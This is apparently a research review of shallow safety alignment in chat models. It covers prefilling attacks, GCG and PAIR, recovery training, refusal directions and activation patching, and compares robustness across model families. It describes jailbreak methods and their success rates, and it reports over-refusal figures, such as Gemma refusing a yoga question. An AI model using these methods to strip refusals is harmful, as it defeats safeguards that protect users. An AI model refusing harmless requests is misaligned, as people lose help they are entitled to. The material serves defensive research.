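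Llama 3 is more clearly vulnerable when longer openings are prefilled. Bach and colleagues measured a 47.5% success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four prefilled tokens and 90.1% with the whole target opening. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), which tests a new safety method, reports that Llama-3-8B still complied with 83.5% to 87.5% of requests after further safety training. The rate barely changed between 5 and 25 prefilled tokens, which again suggests that most of the protection is lost in the first few tokens. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports a clearer rise with prefill length and cites a finding that the first refusal token usually appears within the first 20 tokens of a refusal.

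Recent models also have this weakness. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found near-perfect attack success rates on most of the recent open models tested when the attacker could choose among several openings.

A chat model that continues a harmful reply still differs from a base model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) prefilled Gemma-2-9B's replies with 500 tokens of harmful text, after which the model refused 0.4% of AdvBench requests. Inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of the reply raised the refusal rate to 90.8%. The model could still refuse 500 tokens in, but it had learned to do so at the start of a turn. The phrase "a few tokens deep" therefore describes when these models refuse better than it describes what they have learned about harmful text.

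### Changing the opening through the prompt

Prefilling requires control over the reply, but several prompt attacks aim for the same result indirectly. GCG and PRS search for prompt text that makes an agreeing opening more likely. In the earlier example, they would try to raise the 0.001, since the 0.9 is already high. Varying the sampling settings can have a similar effect, because it makes unusual first tokens more common. Qi and colleagues found that varying these settings alone produced harmful replies to 54.9% of HEx-PHI requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

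An attacker can also ask for a particular opening. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) told GPT-4 to start its reply with an enthusiastic phrase, and it answered requests it would otherwise have refused. When they replaced the phrase with a simple greeting, the attack stopped working. Both prompts specified an opening, so its wording must have mattered.

It is much less clear that attacks such as PAIR work by changing the opening of the reply. Almost any successful attack produces a reply that does not start with a refusal, so an agreeing opening does not show that the opening caused the harmful answer. PAIR might instead make the whole request look harmless, with the agreeing opening as a by-product. To test these explanations, researchers could use PAIR's prompt but force the reply to start with a refusal, then use the original request and force the reply to start with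 the opening that PAIR had produced.

Boreiko and colleagues found that Gemma-7B could open with agreement without going on to give a harmful answer. Replies can also turn harmful without an agreeing opening. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) let the reply begin as a normal refusal, then inserted a short harmful passage at a random point. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B went on to give harmful answers more than 75% of the time. Ten inserted tokens could be enough, even after a long refusal. This attack needs internal access, so it does not show how prompt attacks work, but it is evidence against the idea that the opening is uniquely important. Lyu and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is that language models tend to continue in the same vein as the preceding text, at any position.

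### Teaching a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues tried to deepen alignment with "safety recovery examples", each of which contains a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful reply and then an abrupt refusal. The examples are incoherent as ordinary writing, which is partly intentional, because people who write training data would be unlikely to produce such text.

Qi and colleagues built the examples from 256 harmful requests. In half of the training samples, the refusal came immediately, as in normal refusal training, and in the other half it followed 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also trained the model on harmless requests paired with its own earlier replies, to preserve its ordinary behaviour. Meta has not published the full training pipeline for Llama 2, so the researchers fine-tuned the finished chat model instead of training one from scratch.

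| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The KL divergence at later tokens of harmful replies rose, as intended, and the model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

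Prefilling with five tokens lost 93% of its success, while GCG lost 71% on AdvBench and only half on HEx-PHI. If GCG worked purely by changing the opening, a model that could recover from a harmful opening should have resisted GCG about as well as prefilling. GCG may have kept more of its success because its text stays in the prompt throughout the reply and can keep affecting later tokens.

The recovery-trained model had also seen more ordinary refusals than the original, and these might have helped by themselves. Lyu and colleagues tested this possibility for prefilling. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same 256 requests, once with immediate refusals only and once with refusals that followed a harmful beginning. With 25 prefilled tokens, the attack succeeded on 75.3% of requests to the first version and 3.8% to the second. The harmful beginnings clearly caused this difference. None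 of these studies reports the same comparison for GCG, so the additional ordinary refusals could explain some of the decline in GCG's success rate.

Bach and colleagues repeated recovery training on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and GCG's success rate dropped much further, from 51.0% to 1.6%. But they report a spread of 42.9 percentage points around the 51.0% figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

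Recovery training also works on Llama 3.1, at least near the depth used in training. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recover from harmful beginnings of exactly 50 tokens. Prefilling then succeeded on 1.3% of requests with 25 tokens and 4.2% with 50, but beyond the trained length it succeeded on 20.6% with 75 tokens and 29.0% with 100.

Zhang and colleagues gave recovery-trained models longer passages of harmful text, up to thousands of tokens. At 500 tokens, these models refused only about 40% of the time. Lyu and colleagues' trained Llama 3.1 model was more vulnerable when the harmful passage appeared in the middle of a refusal, where 25 tokens succeeded on 18.3% of requests. Recovery training extended the protection further into the response, but the protection still had a limit. None of these groups applied the training to Mistral-7B, where it would have to teach much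 of the refusal behaviour as well as extend it beyond the first few tokens.

Qi and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks might defeat their method. Later methods are meant to protect the whole reply. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports high divergence from the base model even at late tokens.

### Why training stops at the opening

The training data partly explains why protection is concentrated in the first few tokens. During supervised fine-tuning, the model sees refusals that start at the first token, because people do not normally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. During reinforcement learning, it receives scores for its own replies. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

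Preference data seem to have a similar bias. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (a different group from the one that defined shallow alignment) found that the signal distinguishing a preferred reply from a rejected one is often in the early tokens.

Three mathematical analyses address why the training signal would weaken after the opening of a reply. In November 2025, Bach and colleagues argued that the gradient, which tells the training program how to adjust the model's weights, is stronger for early tokens. Early tokens affect the prediction of every token that follows, while a late token contributes mainly to its own prediction. They also argued that a signal from late in the reply weakens as it passes through a longer context.

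This account fits the decline in KL divergence but does not fully explain it. A language model uses the same weights at every position, so a strong update made for the first token could also change the model's behaviour at the hundredth.

Bach and colleagues have experimental evidence that the base model's remaining preferences matter. As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated text, they lowered the probability of tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did. The success rate of a four-token prefilling attack fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on tests of general ability. The intervention pushed the model much further from its base than Meta's training had, even at the start of the reply, so it did more than restore the signal missing from later tokens.

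In June 2026, Lyu and colleagues gave a more precise reason. When a model learns to imitate a reply, the upward push on the score of the correct next token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98. Once training has taught the model to begin a refusal, the base model's existing abilities are enough to finish it. After a few words, the next word may already have a probability of 0.95, which leaves a push of only 0.05.

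The same reasoning applies to DPO. Late tokens of the rejected, harmful reply are also predictable from what came before, so the training does little to make them less likely. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model is almost certain of each token after some point, training with either method changes the model very little beyond that point, provided the updates are small enough.

Real models are less certain than the proof assumes. Lyu and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. At that value the push is still half of its maximum, and the proof's key bound no longer rules anything out. They acknowledge that their data support only a weaker version of the assumption. Their analysis explains why training should have less effect later in the reply, but not why it should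 have almost none.

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning provides a training signal at a token only to the extent that the choice of that token changes the harm expected from the complete reply. If a reply has opened with a refusal and every likely continuation is harmless, the expected harm is zero whichever token comes next. If the reply is already certain to count as harmful, the next token makes no difference either. Young calls the point after which the outcome is settled the harm horizon, and proves that tokens after that point contribute nothing to the gradient of expected harm.

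Young concludes from this that standard training methods cannot produce deep alignment, however well developers apply them. The proof does not support so strong a conclusion for real models. If a model has even a small chance of returning to a refusal after a harmful opening, the outcome is not yet settled and some training signal remains. Because all token positions share the same weights, training on the opening can also affect later tokens that supply no signal of their own.

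Young's analysis helps explain why recovery examples are effective. Young considers adding a penalty for failing to return to refusal words after a harmful beginning. Past the harm horizon, this penalty raises the log-odds of recovery by a fixed amount. For example, if the base model would recover 1% of the time, an increase of 5 in the log-odds would bring the rate to about 60%. If the penalty discounts later tokens, the increase shrinks with depth.

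### When the model does not recognise the request

A year before Qi and colleagues, Wei and colleagues proposed a different explanation of why safety training fails. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, and described two causes.

They call one of these causes competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. For example, the prompt can ask for an enthusiastic opening. The model follows this harmless-looking instruction, and a refusal would then be an unlikely continuation. In another attack, they forbade the model to use the usual words of refusal. When they reversed the rules so that the prompt encouraged apologies, the model gave no harmful answers to the test requests.

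This explanation is compatible with shallow alignment. Wei and colleagues describe why a model would abandon a refusal at the start of its response, and Qi and colleagues describe why it doesn't go back to refusing later.

Mismatched generalisation, the other cause, is a more serious rival explanation. A model learns from far more varied text in pretraining than in safety training, so it can understand some requests that its safety training does not cover. Wei and colleagues encoded harmful requests in a format that GPT-4 could read but that its refusal examples probably did not include, and GPT-4 answered them. The model may never have been likely to refuse such requests, so the attack does not have to push it away from a refusal.

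Requests in ordinary language can have the same effect, as the past-tense rewordings and Llama-3-8B's weaker refusals in Mandarin and Italian showed. In the equation for a harmful reply, the new wording changes x, and the probability of an agreeing first token may rise from 0.001 to 0.6 without any search for a special opening. Shallow alignment can explain why the model continues after that token, but not why the new wording makes the token more likely.

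*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends this view, arguing that safety training only makes existing refusal patterns more likely and so is unlikely to protect against unfamiliar attacks. The argument is based on an analogy with studies of mathematical reasoning. The AttentionSwitch result is some evidence against it, since a defence trained only on plain requests rejected most disguised ones.

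Recovery training offers a way to compare the two accounts. Even if a model fails to recognise a reworded request, its reply will soon contain harmful text, and recovery training should then make it refuse. This did not happen with Gemma-2-9B, where Zhang and colleagues found that AutoDAN, which rewrites prompts, succeeded on 92% of requests to the original model and 94% to a recovery-trained one. Recovery training did make prompt attacks on Llama-2-7B less successful, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests, so the model may simply have become more cautious.

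The encoded requests provide some evidence against a strictly shallow account. GPT-4 was most vulnerable when Wei and colleagues asked it to encode its answer as well. They infer that a readable answer sometimes led the model to refuse partway through writing it. Some models can therefore use what they have already written to correct an early mistake, which we would not expect if protection were limited to the first few tokens.

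Zhang and colleagues' measurements suggest how the two problems can combine. They compared the internal values of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during harmful and harmless conversations. Immediately after the prompt, the two kinds were hard to tell apart. They became easier to separate further into the reply, but only when the researchers inserted the turn marker and read the values there. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot of a single layer, so it is only suggestive. It is consistent with a model that has not recognised the request as harmful when it chooses its opening. By the time the harm is obvious, the model would be past the point where it learned to refuse.

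An attack can be spread over several messages, each of which can look innocent. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *SHALLOWDEFEND* that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct replied safely in only 59.9% of tests of such attacks, averaged over five benchmarks. They attribute this to shallow alignment, because the conversation makes it seem natural for the model to begin its reply agreeably.

Ma and colleagues' own experiment points at least as much to a problem recognizing harmful intent. They instructed the model to assess the user's intent and state a decision before replying. When they forced the decision to be a refusal, every reply was safe, even without further training. When the model made the decision itself, only 66.3% of replies were safe, because it often failed to choose refusal. Training it to decide correctly raised the safe share to 90.4% but roughly doubled over-refusal on XSTest, from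 10.0% to 20.4%.

Translation would allow a cleaner test on the models discussed here. Researchers could train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on recovery examples in English only, then measure how often prefilling in English and plain harmful requests in Mandarin succeed. If shallow alignment caused both weaknesses, both success rates should fall. If only the prefilling rate fell, the model would still need refusal examples in Mandarin, no matter how deep its alignment in English was.

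## How refusal is represented inside the model

Researchers also call refusal "shallow" when it depends on only a few of a model's internal components. This is separate from how many tokens into a reply the protection reaches. A model might still refuse hundreds of tokens into a harmful reply but rely on one small component to do so. An attacker who disables that component could remove most of the protection at once.

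### The refusal direction

Activations are the numbers that represent each token between a model's layers. Each layer adds to them first through its attention heads and then through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

A direction is a pattern of change across the numbers. Suppose a model used only two numbers per token, and they averaged (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The direction from harmless to harmful would be (4, 0), which means raising the first number and leaving the second unchanged. In a real model, the pattern spans thousands of numbers.

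*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified a single direction in the model's activations that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models. The models had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and included Llama-3-8B-Instruct but none from Mistral AI. Suppressing the direction made the models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse, with little effect on their other abilities. Strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

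Suppressing the refusal direction requires access to the model's internals, but Arditi and colleagues found that prompt text of the kind GCG produces also weakened the direction's signal inside the model.

Some models could still refuse with the direction suppressed. On 159 HarmBench requests, the attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B was 79.9% without its default system prompt and 22.6% with it. The system prompt made little difference on Qwen 7B (74.8% without it and 79.2% with it). Llama 2's prompt contains safety instructions and Qwen's does not, but further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggested that the wording only partly explained the difference between the models.

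### One direction or several

Later work found a more complicated structure. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for sets of directions b₁, b₂, … such that any mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …, with every λ at least zero

also controls refusal. Such a set forms a cone. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

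Different kinds of refusal also have different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering the model along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The researchers attribute this to a core of features shared by all the refusals, with other features affecting their style. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) instead favours the view that Gemma-2-9B has two distinct refusal circuits, one for harmful content and one that deflects by talking about the model itself.

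Models also appear to represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *Minionese* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found a different direction for each. Under some attacks, the model no longer refused, although its activations still marked the request as harmful. A harmful reply alone therefore does not show that the model failed to recognise the harm.

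### Repeated openings and a concentrated direction

The two senses of "shallow" may be connected through the training data. When a model learns to start a refusal with a certain token, training pushes its activations towards values that make that token more likely. If all the example refusals start with the same word, training pushes the activations in similar directions for each example. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, investigated whether this makes refusal easier to suppress.

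Labunets measured concentration with the stable rank, which is 1 when all the variation lies along one direction and higher when several directions share it. For a table recording the first token of each example refusal, it has a simple form:

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals with the most common first token)

If 40 refusals all start with the same token, the stable rank is 1. If they are spread as evenly as possible over 16 tokens, the most common tokens each appear three times and the stable rank is 40/3, or about 13.

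In the main experiment, Labunets trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different first tokens in the refusals from 1 to 16. Labunets tested each version when it first refused at least 60% of the questions. When the refusals had more varied openings, the activations were less concentrated, and suppressing a single direction removed less of the refusal behaviour.

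This evidence comes from one very small model and harmless questions. Labunets did not test attacks that suppress several directions, and thinks varied openings are unlikely to be a complete defence.

Labunets also compared OLMo's released checkpoints. The base model had no working refusal direction, but the model had one after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Suppressing this direction removed less refusal in the SFT checkpoint than in later checkpoints. Similarly, Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint resisted attacks best. OLMo's refusal direction hardly changed after SFT, so its geometry does not explain the difference between OLMo's checkpoints.

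### Three training methods on the same base models

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, asked whether the training method affects how a model computes refusals. (This is a different group from the Nguyen and colleagues who compared jailbreak benchmarks.) They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B from their base versions in three ways:

- Plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used example replies only.
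- Reasoning-augmented SFT added written reasoning about whether the request was safe before the reply.
- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) taught the model to imitate a preferred reply while making it more likely relative to a rejected one. Unlike DPO, it does not need a copy of the earlier model for comparison.

The researchers tested the models on 2,000 harmful prompts with disguised intent from WildJailbreak and 420 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, which include plain requests and six kinds of attack. They used Llama Guard 3 to classify whether the replies were harmful. To measure over-refusal, they searched for refusal phrases in replies to 250 harmless XSTest prompts.

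| Model and training | Success on WildJailbreak | Success on StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
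| Qwen3-8B, base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO had the lowest attack success rate on both test sets for all three models. Plain SFT had the worst trade-off, since it caused the most over-refusal in every model and reduced attack success on WildJailbreak by only 7.7 percentage points on Llama. Lower attack success did not always come with more over-refusal. Among the three trained versions of Llama, the ORPO version had the lowest rates of both.

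Adding reasoning helped much more on StrongREJECT than on WildJailbreak. On Llama, it cut the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 34.3% to 6.7%, but the change on WildJailbreak was within the margin of error. In one WildJailbreak example, the request was for social media posts that spread a rumour in coded language. The model wrongly classified the request as safe in its written reasoning, then wrote the posts.

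The training data differed as well as the training objective, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the comparison as varying only the objective. Both SFT versions used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needs pairs of replies, so the researchers built a different set of 11,179 prompts by matching those 4,000 with the original BeaverTails data. If all 11,179 came from BeaverTails, as the description implies, ORPO had nearly three times as many safety prompts and no ordinary harmless ones, which could account for some of its advantage.

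The ORPO version of Llama was also weak in general. Before steering was applied in the tests described below, it answered 28.5% of 200 multiple-choice knowledge questions correctly, compared with 35.5% for the SFT version and about 25% expected from guessing. A model this weak may give fewer harmful answers partly because it gives fewer useful answers of any kind.

The attack prompts were fixed in advance, so the results do not show how the three methods would compare against GCG or PAIR.

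### What activation patching measures

Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching to find out which parts of each model affect refusal. They ran each model on a harmful prompt and a harmless one, then ran the harmful prompt again with the activations at one layer replaced by those from the harmless prompt. If the model became much less likely to refuse, the replaced activations carried information that affected refusal.

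They measured this inclination as the score of the most likely refusal token minus that of the most likely compliance token, written L:

effect = (L_patched − L_harmful) / (L_harmless − L_harmful)

For example, suppose L is 6 for the harmful prompt, −2 for the harmless one and 2 after patching. The effect is (2 − 6) / (−2 − 6) = 0.5, so patching moved L halfway to its value on the harmless prompt. An effect of 0 means patching did not change L. A negative effect means patching made refusal more likely, so the original activations had been suppressing it.

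The researchers used 256 pairs of prompts. After testing whole layers, they tested the MLPs and the most important attention heads in the five layers with the largest effects.

In all nine trained models, the effect peaked in the late layers. This is partly a consequence of the method, because activations at a late layer already contain the results of the earlier ones. The results for individual components are more informative:

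| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | One attention head had the largest effect, against refusal (−0.33) | Many components had similar effects in favour of refusal | Mostly MLPs, in favour of refusal |
| SFT with reasoning | One MLP dominated, in favour of refusal (+0.90) | Uneven, with MLPs pushing both ways | Mostly MLPs, one strongly against refusal (−0.36) |
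| ORPO | Smaller effects spread across MLPs | Many components had similar effects in favour of refusal | Mostly MLPs, in favour of refusal |

In all three models, the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from SFT with reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasoning examples produce a distinct kind of refusal computation. This conclusion is better supported than any claim about ORPO because the two SFT versions used matched prompts.

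The researchers also connect these patterns to the attack results. On Llama, the attention head that opposed refusal had a weaker effect after SFT with reasoning (−0.20) and ORPO (−0.15), and attack success fell in the same order. They suggest that attention heads are sensitive to wording, which would leave the SFT version open to role play and similar framing. Role-play prompts succeeded on 65% of StrongREJECT requests to that version. But three versions of one model are too few to establish the link. The patching also used plain requests, so it did not measure what happens inside the model during an attack.

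### A claimed three-way trade-off

Nguyen and colleagues argue that safe refusal should be spread over many components, that strengthening it should leave the model's general ability intact, and that developers should be able to correct it with small, local edits. None of their nine models had all three properties. They call this an alignment trilemma.

They tested the last two properties by steering, adding a multiple of the refusal direction to the activations as the model runs. On Llama, this quickly destroyed general ability. At moderate strength, the SFT version's score on the knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to zero. Steering worked much better on Gemma. For the version trained with reasoning, success on a sample of WildJailbreak prompts fell from 36.0% to 17.2%, while the knowledge score stayed at about 43%. Qwen was in between. Attack success dropped a lot, but the model also lost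 ability at high strength.

Steering in the opposite direction reduced over-refusal in Gemma's ORPO version from 31.6% to 20.4%, while attack success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. Changing a single attention head helped little in Gemma and made Llama repeat the question or a single word.

Part of the trade-off follows from the definitions. If many components can each support refusal, changing one should have little effect, so refusal will be hard to correct with a small edit. But concentrated refusal was not always easy to correct either, since editing the most influential head in the SFT version of Llama broke the model's output.

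The evidence for a conflict with general ability is weaker. Gemma's ORPO version had spread-out refusal, and steering barely affected its knowledge score. Nguyen and colleagues count its over-refusal as a failure to keep safety separate from usefulness, but their definition uses a different test. Gemma's SFT version over-refused even more. The trilemma therefore describes problems in these nine models but does not show that a better method would face the same choice.

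### Moving refusal from one model to another

Activation patching shows where information about refusal is present while a model runs. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) instead asked which weights store the behaviour. In two pairs of models, they copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a counterpart of the same design. They then tested the hybrids on harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered.

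The MLP weights carried most of the refusal behaviour. In the larger test, on a 7-billion-parameter pair based on Qwen, the hybrid with all the MLP weights copied refused 61 of 100 harmful prompts, compared with 8 for the hybrid with all the attention weights copied. The MLP weights also carried most of the over-refusal in this pair, with the MLP hybrid refusing 33 of 100 similarly selected harmless prompts and the attention hybrid refusing 2. In the second pair, based on Llama-3.1-8B, copying the MLP weights again produced more refusals of harmful prompts than copying the attention weights.

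Zong and colleagues divided the MLP weights into four-layer blocks and added the blocks one at a time, always choosing the one that increased refusals most. In all six searches, the first block added was layers 8 to 11, counting from zero. They conclude that refusal is concentrated in the middle of the network.

The figures support a weaker conclusion. Layers 8 to 11 alone produced 13 refusals on the 100 harmful prompts, compared with 11 from the next best block and 61 from all the MLPs together. In the Llama pair, no single block produced more than 2 refusals on 30 prompts, and on one of the three test sets none produced any. Layers 8 to 11 came first there only because the researchers broke ties by counting other safe answers.

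A block's contribution also depended on which others were already in place, so its score in isolation is a poor measure of its importance. In the larger test, six of the seven MLP blocks together produced 64 refusals, and adding the last reduced the number to 61. On one test set in the Llama pair, adding a seventh block reduced refusals from 8 to 4.

### Does localised refusal mean fragile refusal?

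Zong and colleagues suggest that the concentration of refusal in a small share of a model's weights could explain why small changes can weaken its safety training. Their experiment does not test this, because it shows which weights can produce refusal when copied into another model, not whether the safety-trained model would stop refusing without them. More direct evidence comes from Arditi and colleagues, who disabled refusal by removing just one direction.

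Prompt attacks can weaken the component that refusal depends on through text alone. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong found that the refusal direction was up to 83% weaker under six prompt attacks than with the plain harmful requests. The suppression experiments show that weakening this direction can be enough to prevent refusal, although the measurements alone don't establish that it caused these attacks to succeed.

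Spreading refusal over several directions does not necessarily make it harder to suppress. Coalson and Hong trained two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse while they suppressed refusal directions, finding a new one in each of ten rounds. For one version they suppressed only the latest direction, and for the other they suppressed all those found so far. Both versions ended up with several directions that could cause refusal when strengthened. But when the researchers suppressed all ten, harmful compliance reached 97% in the first version and only 1% in the second. The first version's directions depended on one another, while the second was protected by redundancy, meaning it could still refuse without those ten, and counting directions would not reveal this difference.

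The Gemma results also fit poorly with a simple link between how concentrated refusal is and how vulnerable a model is to attack. In the SFT version, refusal was spread evenly over many components, yet attacks succeeded on 31.0% of StrongREJECT prompts. Refusal was less evenly spread in the version trained with reasoning, where attacks succeeded on 7.9%.

*Addition by Subtraction* warns that more distributed refusal may spread to harmless prompts. The Gemma results fit this concern, since the two versions with evenly spread refusal over-refused on more than 30% of prompts, compared with 0.8% for the uneven one. In Llama, however, the ORPO version had more diffuse refusal than the SFT version but over-refused less.

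Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, caution that localised refusal does not show that a model's safety as a whole is merely an added filter. Safety may involve more than refusing. Zong and colleagues, for instance, saw hybrids give safe answers that were not refusals. Ulurmak and Kurban also argue that findings from particular models do not justify a general division into "deep" and "shallow" alignment. Nguyen and colleagues used the same SFT data and method on Llama and Gemma, and found that one attention head had the largest effect in Llama, while refusal was spread almost evenly over the components tested in Gemma.

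## Differences between model families and sizes

Model families also differ widely in how well they resist attacks. HarmBench (Mazeika et al.) made the broadest comparison, testing 18 attack methods on 33 models, 24 of them open. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, though no attack worked well on all of them.

To study the effect of size, Mazeika and colleagues compared models from six families, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, under four attacks. Attack success rates were similar within each family but differed greatly between families. Within families, robustness did not correlate with size, although earlier research had suggested that larger models were harder to attack. They concluded that training data and methods affect robustness far more than size does.

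The comparison supports the claim about size better than the claim about training, because families also differ in architecture and vocabulary, and either could contribute to the gaps between them. Another HarmBench experiment gives more direct evidence about training. The researchers fine-tuned the Mistral 7B base model to refuse requests containing GCG text, which they kept updating as the model changed. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat.

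The new model also resisted every attack better than Zephyr 7B, a chat model that other developers built from the same base. Its advantage was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP. Averaged over all attacks, only the two Llama 2 models were more robust, so post-training alone brought a 7B model close to the top of the benchmark.

### Plain refusal and resistance to attack

Model families that respond safely to plain harmful requests at almost the same rate can differ widely under attack. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sent 520 AdvBench requests to several chat models, first unaltered and then inside each of six prewritten attack templates. The table shows the share of replies that a judge rated safe, with models ordered from the smallest drop under attack to the largest.

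| Model | Plain requests | With attack templates | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 99.8% | 86.5% | 13.3 |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 99.8% | 84.3% | 15.5 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 100.0% | 79.0% | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 23.4 |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B, thinking mode | 75.0% | 42.1% | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 54.8% | 21.7% | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | 97.3% | 52.0% | 45.3 |
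| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.8% | 35.4% | 59.4 |

Qwen2.5-7B was only 5 percentage points behind Llama-2-7B on plain requests, but 51 points behind with the templates. The templates were fixed and involved no search, so a persistent attacker could probably do better against all of these models.

The three generations of Qwen are similar in size, but their safe rates under attack differ widely, at 79.0%, 35.4% and 75.6%. A family's robustness may be stable across sizes, as in HarmBench, and still change between releases, so results for Qwen2.5 are weak evidence about Qwen3.

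Qwen3-8B has an optional thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Turning it on lowered the safe rate under attack by almost 24 points, with no change in the model's weights. The drop was similar on HarmBench requests, from 64.3% to 41.9%. Huawei's Pangu model also did worse in its thinking mode, even on plain requests.

Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that each step of reasoning is another point at which the attacker's prompt can lead the model to comply, but they did not test this. Earlier, Zaremba and colleagues (2025) found that more reasoning made models harder to attack. The effect of reasoning may depend on whether developers trained the model to reason about safety or only about problems such as mathematics.

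A short safety instruction in the system prompt changed the ranking. It raised Qwen3-8B's safe rate under attack from 75.6% to 98.8%, above Llama-2-7B's 95.5% with the same instruction. In thinking mode, Qwen3-8B's safe rate rose from 52.0% to 90.8%. Much of the gap between these families therefore depended on how the models behaved without a safety instruction.

Llama 2's resistance also came with frequent refusals of harmless requests. On XSTest requests placed in the same attack templates, Llama-2-7B refused 83.4% and Qwen3-8B refused 42.8%. XSTest contains 250 harmless requests and 200 harmful ones, so Llama must have refused at least 70% of the harmless ones, even if it refused every harmful one. Some of its robustness seems to come from a general tendency to refuse text that looks like an attack.

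### Longer conversations and newer models

Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, compared eight open models for Cisco, which sells AI security products. They sent each model 1,024 single messages. In a second test, they used GPT-3.5 Turbo to hold conversations with the models, usually of five to ten turns, aimed at 96 harmful goals. GPT-3.5 Turbo adapted its messages to the models' replies, using five strategies, including role play and gradual escalation. It also judged whether the attacks had succeeded.

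| Model | Success with single messages | Success in conversations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

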